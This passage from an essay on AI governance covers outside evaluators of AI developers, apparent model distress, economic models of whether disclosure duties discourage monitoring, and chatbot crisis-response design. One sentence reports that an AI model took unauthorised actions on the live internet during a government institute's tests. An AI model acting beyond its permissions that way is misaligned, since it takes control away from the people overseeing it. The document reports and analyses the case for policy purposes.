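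An exception for harm to outsiders would solve much of the problem without exposing trade secrets. The developer would have to notify the affected person or organisation within, say, 48 hours, and if it did not, the evaluator could do so. Accountants already have a similar freedom under their international standard when a breach is about to cause substantial harm.

METR's separate agreement to investigate the Claude break-ins avoids the problem by defining the scope broadly. For an initial eight weeks, METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Another incident found in those records would fall within its task. Anthropic found the January break-in while assembling the files, before the investigation began, which suggests that preparing for an outside review can make a company read its own records more carefully.

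Critics doubt that these arrangements will hold when a finding is seriously damaging. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Gyges goes further, arguing that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

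The most important point is authority. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. By refusing payment from Anthropic, METR removes one source of pressure, though it still needs access to do its work. A law that guaranteed access for a fixed term would protect an evaluator better than any promise by the developer. An outside tester can report an unwelcome finding, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did on 4 August when it disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

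### Signs that resemble distress

Monitoring occasionally reveals something that might matter for the model's own sake. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing" during training. The model worked out one answer to a mathematics problem, repeatedly wrote a different one, and produced increasingly agitated text about its failure to stop. Interpretability researchers found that a pattern associated with panic and anxiety was active during these episodes.

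Finding a representation of panic in the model is not good evidence that the model suffered. It learned from human writing, so it may represent panic in order to write convincingly about it, just as it represents Paris or the colour red. Nobody has a test that can distinguish such a representation from an experience. But it would be rash to conclude that the model experienced nothing, and Anthropic treats the question as open.

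Anthropic has promised some modest precautions. In 2025 it gave certain Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and interviewing models before retiring them. Its constitution for Claude says the company monitors training for signs of distress and has begun to build similar systems for models it uses internally. Anthropic now looks for these signs deliberately, so they have become secondary findings there.

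A developer can act on a sign of apparent distress without deciding whether the model feels anything. In Anthropic's published example of answer thrashing, the training program had been rewarding the wrong answer. Correcting that error would improve the model's mathematics and remove whatever was causing the apparent distress.

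## Whether duties to act discourage monitoring

A company that must act on whatever its monitors reveal can save money by monitoring less. If many companies do so, the duty leaves more people unprotected. 정 describes a paradox in which a company that screens conversations may bear more liability than one that does not. Lior, who favours a narrow duty to warn, thinks a broad one could lead companies to stop monitoring entirely, although courts would probably not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

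The worry that duties to act discourage monitoring is older than AI. In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company paid for an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that the state would never have known of the violations without the company's own review. The case gave other brewers who followed it a good reason not to commission similar reviews.

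### What economic models predict

Economists have mostly studied this problem by looking at companies that can test their own products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, consider a free test that sellers can run without buyers knowing. If sellers may keep the result secret, buyers assume that a silent seller has run the test and is hiding a bad result, so sellers do best to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, a silent seller may simply not have tested, so buyers no longer assume the worst and some sellers prefer not to test.

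In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) ask how much a company would pay to test whether its product is safe. In a hypothetical example, the product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $10m if customers learn it is safe, $3m if they learn it is dangerous, and $6m if they know the company has not tested it.

- If the company must publish the result, testing brings in $6.5m on average, which is $0.5m more than not testing. It will pay up to $0.5m for the test.
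- If the company may stay silent, customers are suspicious of silence, so a silent company earns perhaps $5m. Testing brings in $10m after good news and $5m after bad news, an average of $7.5m. The company will pay up to $2.5m.

More companies therefore test when they can hide the results. Society gains from the extra good results they publish but loses because customers never learn about the bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger, and they found no simple way to predict which.

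Their result changes under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. Customers then expect compensation and do not need the information, so a disclosure duty makes no difference. The company still wants to know the risk, because it has to set a price that covers the claims. Strict liability therefore removes the incentive to stay ignorant. Applied to chatbots, however, it would make a company pay for every crime that a user had mentioned to its chatbot.

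An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favourable to disclosure duties. It concludes that sellers who may keep secrets gather too much information, and that making them disclose it is desirable. Shavell's model assumes that buyer and seller initially know equally little, an assumption that Bar-Gill and Porat drop in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017). In their example, a homeowner suspects that underground water is damaging the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If owners must pass on the surveyor's report, those with strong suspicions do not hire one, because they would rather let buyers assume the house is average. These are the owners whose houses most need repair. An AI company may likewise choose not to investigate if complaints have already led it to suspect that its chatbot harms vulnerable users.

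Fear of a regulator's response can discourage a company from running even free tests. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company and a regulator that both want to withdraw a product if it is clearly unsafe, but the regulator would also withdraw it on weaker evidence. If every result is public, the company may stop testing early to avoid producing that weaker evidence, and so may never discover a serious danger. Private testing can then leave both better off, but only if their standards are far apart. If their standards are close, the regulator does better when it sees every result.

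Tougher enforcement has a similar drawback. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that larger fines for hiding the results of drug trials make companies more honest but also make them run fewer trials. The best fine may therefore be smaller than the largest one the law could impose.

These models fit findings about an AI model better than findings about its users. A developer loses customers if it reports that its model deceives people, just as a manufacturer does if it reports a dangerous product. Herresthal's result is a reason not to make developers report every faint sign of deception, since they might stop running the tests that would reveal a serious case. A user's suicide plan has little effect on what other customers will pay. When a company detects one, its main concern is that its own records will help someone sue it.

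### Penalties for not looking

Pfaff and Sanchirico analyse that concern with a model in which a company that investigates itself is more likely to get caught, because the investigation leaves documents behind. In one of their examples, the regulator catches 30% of violators that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that have not. If a violation does $300,000 of harm and the fine is $1m, the expected fine is $300,000 for violators that have investigated, which equals the harm, and $150,000 for those that have not. Raising the fine to $2m for violators that have not investigated would bring their expected fine up to $300,000 and remove the advantage of not investigating.

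A regulator often cannot tell whether a company has investigated, but it does know how it learned of the violation. In the same example, the regulator finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases where it catches a company that investigated, and in 20% of the cases where it catches one that did not. It can therefore set a lower fine when it finds such a document. If the fine is one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one, a company faces the same expected fine whether or not it investigates.

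In AI cases, the flags are the revealing documents. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* can allege 377 flags only because OpenAI's software scored their son's messages. A court that counts flags against a company should therefore be at least as hard on a company that had good reason to screen for suicide risk and chose not to. This is no reason for leniency toward a company whose staff read a warning and ignored it, since they could have acted on it.

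Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine for harm that a company would have prevented if it had investigated. The fine resembles liability based on constructive knowledge. It applies only to companies that did not investigate, so it does not punish those that investigated and acted.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot company is considering a malware monitor. The monitor would be worth $5m a year for catching malware and would cost $2m to run. It would also produce 1,000 incidental findings a year, such as suicide plans and threats. Each finding would cost $2,000 to handle and add $2,000 in expected liability, because someone might later sue over what the company knew. These figures are invented.

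The company's annual result would be

$5m − $2m − (1,000 × $2,000) − (1,000 × $2,000) = −$1m.

The company does not deploy the monitor, which would have earned $3m a year if not for the incidental findings. As a result, both the malware and the 1,000 people in danger go undetected.

One remedy is a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies that look for problems and deal with them properly. If the rule removes the $2m in expected liability, the monitor earns $1m and the company deploys it. Another remedy is to make the company liable for what it should have known. If going without the monitor carries $1.5m in expected liability, the company is better off deploying it and losing $1m.

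The company's third option is to narrow the monitor so that it shows reviewers only the lines of code in a conversation. They would catch less malware, making the monitor worth $4m instead of $5m, but they would come across no suicide plans. The table shows the annual result of each choice, assuming that a company with a narrow monitor is as liable for what it should have known as a company with no monitor.

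| Legal rule | No monitor | Full monitor | Narrow monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for what the company knows | $0 | −$1m | **$2m** |
| Safe harbour | $0 | $1m | **$2m** |
| Liability for what it should have known | −$1.5m | −$1m | **$0.5m** |
| Both remedies together | −$1.5m | **$1m** | $0.5m |

With either remedy alone, the company chooses the narrow monitor. A safe harbour removes the liability but not the $2m cost of handling the findings, so hiding them is still cheaper. The full monitor is the most profitable choice only with both remedies. Different numbers could change this, but people who compare only monitoring with not monitoring will miss the narrow option.

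The safe harbour must also depend on what the company does with its findings. With unconditional protection, the company could run the full monitor, ignore all 1,000 findings and earn $3m. The safe harbour should not cover careless handling either, because part of the $2,000 in liability may compensate people harmed by a mistaken police visit, and cancelling it would leave them to bear the loss.

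The example probably overstates how easily a duty could end monitoring at a large AI company. Such a company needs misuse classifiers to keep criminals off its service and satisfy its business customers, so the value of these classifiers may far exceed the burden of acting on incidental findings. A duty is more likely to affect optional monitoring, such as storing more logs or letting reviewers read more of each conversation.

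### When organisations have looked less

Health researchers sometimes avoid asking a question because of what the answer would require them to do. The last question on the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Many surveys instead use the PHQ-8, which omits that question. Kurt Kroenke and colleagues, who published PHQ-8 results from about 198,000 Americans in 2009, explained that telephone interviewers could not provide adequate help to someone who disclosed such thoughts.

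Leaving the question about suicidal thoughts out of a depression questionnaire can mean missing people at risk. Gregory Simon and colleagues followed about 84,000 American outpatients and found that 4% of those who reported such thoughts nearly every day attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who reported none. But researchers who drop the question are not necessarily avoiding responsibility. They want to measure depression, and the questionnaire does that almost equally well without it. A later analysis of 54 studies found a correlation of 0.996 between the two versions. Asking about suicide and then doing nothing might also be worse than not asking. The burden of responding seems to be the main deterrent, and since a safe harbour would not reduce it, a counsellor on call would help more.

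Legal risk can quickly affect monitoring. On 21 December 2020, EU privacy rules for phone companies began to cover online messaging services, and Facebook stopped scanning its European users' private messages for child sexual abuse material. Over the next 18 weeks, reports concerning the EU fell by 58%, according to NCMEC. Facebook resumed scanning after a temporary exemption permitting voluntary scanning took effect in August 2021.

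Facebook stopped scanning because it risked breaking the law by looking, not because it had a duty to act on what it found. American law already required it to report abuse material, and it had scanned anyway. The new rules did not force every company to stop, and Google, Microsoft and several others said they would continue. The fall in reports also overstates the loss of useful information. Facebook found that more than 90% of what it reported in October and November 2020 was the same as, or looked similar to, earlier material, and that copies of six videos made up more than half.

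The exemption has remained temporary because the EU's governments and parliament could not agree on a permanent law. It was due to end in August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026. In November 2025 the governments settled on a position that would let companies keep scanning voluntarily but not force them to. Short extensions are a poor way to encourage monitoring, since a company has to build systems and hire reviewers without knowing whether scanning will be legal in two years.

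Facebook's suicide detection followed a similar course. In November 2017 the company announced that it would use software to find posts by people who might be suicidal, and would alert emergency services in serious cases. It planned to offer this in most of the world but not in the EU, where the law specially protects health data. A year later Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. Facebook did not say how many of them were in real danger, so nobody can calculate how many Europeans went without help they needed.

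In 2020 Instagram, which Facebook owns, began using similar software in the EU to detect posts suggesting that a user was in danger. It only hid or removed these posts and did not send them to reviewers who could call an ambulance, citing its discussions with the Irish privacy regulator. Privacy law explains this limit better than fear of a duty to act, because Facebook willingly alerted emergency services elsewhere.

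The allegations closest to deliberate ignorance concern research at Meta, Facebook's parent company. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that current and former employees had given documents to Congress and alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. One researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said a German teenager had told the team that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the recording deleted.

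Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also argued that privacy law requires companies to delete data from children under 13 if a parent has not consented. That requirement could explain deleting a recording, but not an instruction to avoid the subject. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the city could use internal messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised staff to limit research on harm to teenagers. Meta called this routine legal advice and said it had destroyed no findings.

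Even if the allegations are true, a duty to act may not have caused the conduct they describe. The lawyers reportedly became more closely involved after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. Meta may have feared bad publicity and lawsuits over its products more than any obligation to help a particular child, and a safe harbour against liability would not prevent bad publicity.

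Many American companies have kept scanning for child sexual abuse material despite their duty to report it, partly because they have immunity for mistaken reports and would get bad publicity if they stopped. But the law allows companies to scan very little. In 2023 Apple sent 267 reports, while Google sent well over a million. Apple had abandoned a plan to scan users' photos after security researchers objected that governments could misuse the system, so its low number may reflect concern for privacy as well as reluctance to find anything.

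As far as outsiders can tell, the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and Adam Raine have not made OpenAI monitor less. Since the Raine family sued, OpenAI has added alerts to parents and summaries of earlier warning signs, and has loosened its standard for police referrals. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of doing too little with the information it had, so it would gain little by switching off its monitoring software. However, outsiders would notice a new feature much sooner than a decision to keep fewer logs.

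These cases are strong evidence that companies look less when looking itself may be illegal. The evidence that a duty to act has the same effect is weaker. It consists mainly of the missing suicide question, where the main obstacle was practical, and the disputed account of Meta's research.

### Protections for those who look

The best-known system for encouraging organisations to look for their own mistakes is in aviation. Modern aircraft record hundreds of measurements during a flight, such as speed and rate of descent. An airline that analyses them can discover that its crews often approach a certain runway too fast. The same data can show that a particular pilot broke a rule.

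In 1997 only a handful of American airlines ran such a programme, although many foreign airlines had run one for years. The General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, cited an estimate that analysing data from 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save about $1.65m, mostly in fuel and maintenance. Airlines and pilots hesitated because they feared that the regulator, the press or a court would use the data against them. As in the malware example, the tool was worth having for its own purpose, but users found it much less attractive once they considered what else it might reveal.

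In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to use data from approved monitoring programmes to punish airlines or pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts. Airlines must correct the problems they find and must give the FAA combined data. They remove the pilots' names, and usually only a trusted "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can identify a crew and ask what happened.

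Most large American airlines eventually joined. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to an FAA and industry group. But airlines also introduced better collision and terrain warnings in that period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from flight data. A related scheme, in which pilots report their own errors, provides better evidence that protection matters. It lapsed at American Airlines in 2008 after the company and the pilots' union failed to agree on protection from discipline.

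Chatbot companies could copy the gatekeeper by showing most staff only combined figures and letting a small team identify a user in an emergency. The rest of the arrangement is harder to copy. An airline can learn from a fast landing without speaking to the pilot, because the flight is over. But a chatbot company that learns only that 300 users planned suicide last week can't help those users, who may still be in danger.

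American environmental law offers companies more limited protection. Under a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in December 1995, a company that finds a violation through regular self-audits can avoid the punitive part of the fine. Under the original terms, it had to tell the EPA within 10 days and correct the problem within 60. A company that found the violation some other way could have the punitive part reduced by 75%. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Companies wanted more protection, and 21 states had passed laws by 2000 that let companies keep audit results out of court.

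The EPA counted the policy as a success because companies used it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) questioned this by comparing the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than pollution. This was partly because companies could not benefit from the policy if their violations had caused serious harm. But Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that a company might disclose small violations in the hope that inspectors would overlook large ones.

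Companies that disclosed violations later complied with the law more often. The policy may have helped them improve, or the companies that volunteered may already have been trying hardest to comply. Either way, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of how well a safe harbour works. An AI regulator that offers one should check whether companies report the findings that would embarrass them most, and keep inspecting those that report only trivial ones.

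### People who know they are watched

Duties to act can also reduce what a monitor finds by changing what people are willing to write. The best evidence comes from psychotherapy. In a survey of 547 patients that Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber published in 2016, 31% said they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist or lied about them. Blanchard and Farber later asked 66 such patients why. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Many said they would be more honest if they understood what would lead to hospitalization.

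Some people who go on to attempt suicide also hide suicidal thoughts. Julie Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9. Some had no such thoughts when they answered. Others hid them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened to them. These studies are small and rely on people's accounts of their own motives, so they show that people conceal suicidal thoughts but not how much more concealment a change in policy would cause.

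The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted *Tarasoff* laws, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised the number of homicides by about 5%. This could happen if patients avoid treatment or stop talking about violence, or if therapists turn away dangerous patients. An increase that large is hard to believe, because the laws affect only therapy and few murderers are in therapy when they kill. States that adopted the laws may also have differed in other ways. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

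Whether a stricter policy helps more people depends on how many users it deters from confiding and how often it helps the rest. Suppose that 1,000 users would tell a chatbot about a suicide plan, and that a crisis message helps 10% of them, or 100 people. If sending the police helped 30% of those who still confided, it would help more people than the message unless more than two thirds of the users stopped confiding. If it helped only 12%, it would help fewer people if more than a sixth stopped. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any chatbot.

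Chatbot users may have more to lose than therapy patients if they stop confiding, because some of them have nobody else to tell. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 13 to 17 million American adults use general chatbots for mental-health support. It also cites research in which users valued chatbots for being private, affordable and easy to reach.

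But users do not reject every kind of intervention. In a survey of American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a crisis, most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to other services, and worried less about possible harm. Tran and colleagues (2025), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that users' willingness to let a company share their conversations depends on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of names. Because the crisis survey covered only people who had confided in a chatbot, it leaves out anyone who stayed away for fear of monitoring.

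How likely users are to hide problems depends heavily on the response. A crisis number or a message to a friend the user chose is unlikely to scare off many people, but a police visit might. Threats against others also involve possible victims, who gain nothing from an attacker's candour if the company does not act on it. But people frightened by their own violent thoughts may need to talk about them to avoid acting on them, and a low threshold for calling the police would discourage them from talking.

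### Designs that avoid knowing

A company can also build its service to limit what the company learns. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes AI requests on servers designed to prevent Apple's staff from reading the requests, and it keeps no data after replying. If a user described a planned shooting in a request, a reviewer would have no record of it.

Less extreme designs still let a company learn about some problems. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations and sort them into large groups, which analysts can study without reading individual chats. Such a tool might reveal that many users ask about suicide late at night and get poor replies. The company could then correct its chatbot without identifying anyone, though it would not know which users needed help.

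Richardson holds that researchers may narrow a search for good reasons but not to escape responsibility, and the same test applies to these designs. Motives are hard to prove, but a company's other uses of the data provide some evidence. A company that cannot read conversations for any purpose has given up something valuable, which suggests that it does care about its users' privacy. Privacy is a poor excuse if the company keeps conversations readable for advertising or training and hides them only from its safety reviewers. Regulators could ask companies to publish who can read conversations and for what purpose, which would make it harder to disguise deliberate ignorance as a privacy measure.

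Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some companies also limit their liability by designing chatbots to give a user in crisis a standard hotline referral and refuse to say more. A teenager describing their distress for the first time may take this as a rejection and not try again. A user who has had a bad experience with a hotline may get nothing useful from the referral.

Kaveladze and colleagues would prefer chatbots to behave like teachers or religious leaders who have had basic training in suicide prevention. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, stay in the conversation, and help the user find a next step they are willing to take, such as practising a call to a crisis line. It would still recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected. To make this less risky for companies, they suggest a safe harbour for those that can show they follow agreed guidelines.

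Their paper offers an argument, not trial results, and several of its authors work for Microsoft, which would benefit from such protection. Companies also have a better reason for caution than fear of lawsuits, because a chatbot that keeps talking can do harm that a hotline number cannot. ChatGPT's safeguards have weakened during long conversations, and the parents in *Raine* allege that the chatbot made their son's condition worse. Trials are needed to determine whether supportive conversation saves more people than it endangers, and a safe harbour should cover only designs that have done well in them.

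Lawmakers can unintentionally encourage companies to avoid problems rather than help with them. For example, a company could satisfy the crisis rule in Canada's Bill C-34 by showing a fixed message and closing the chat. A better rule for users would require the chatbot to offer human help immediately but let it keep talking until the user reached someone.
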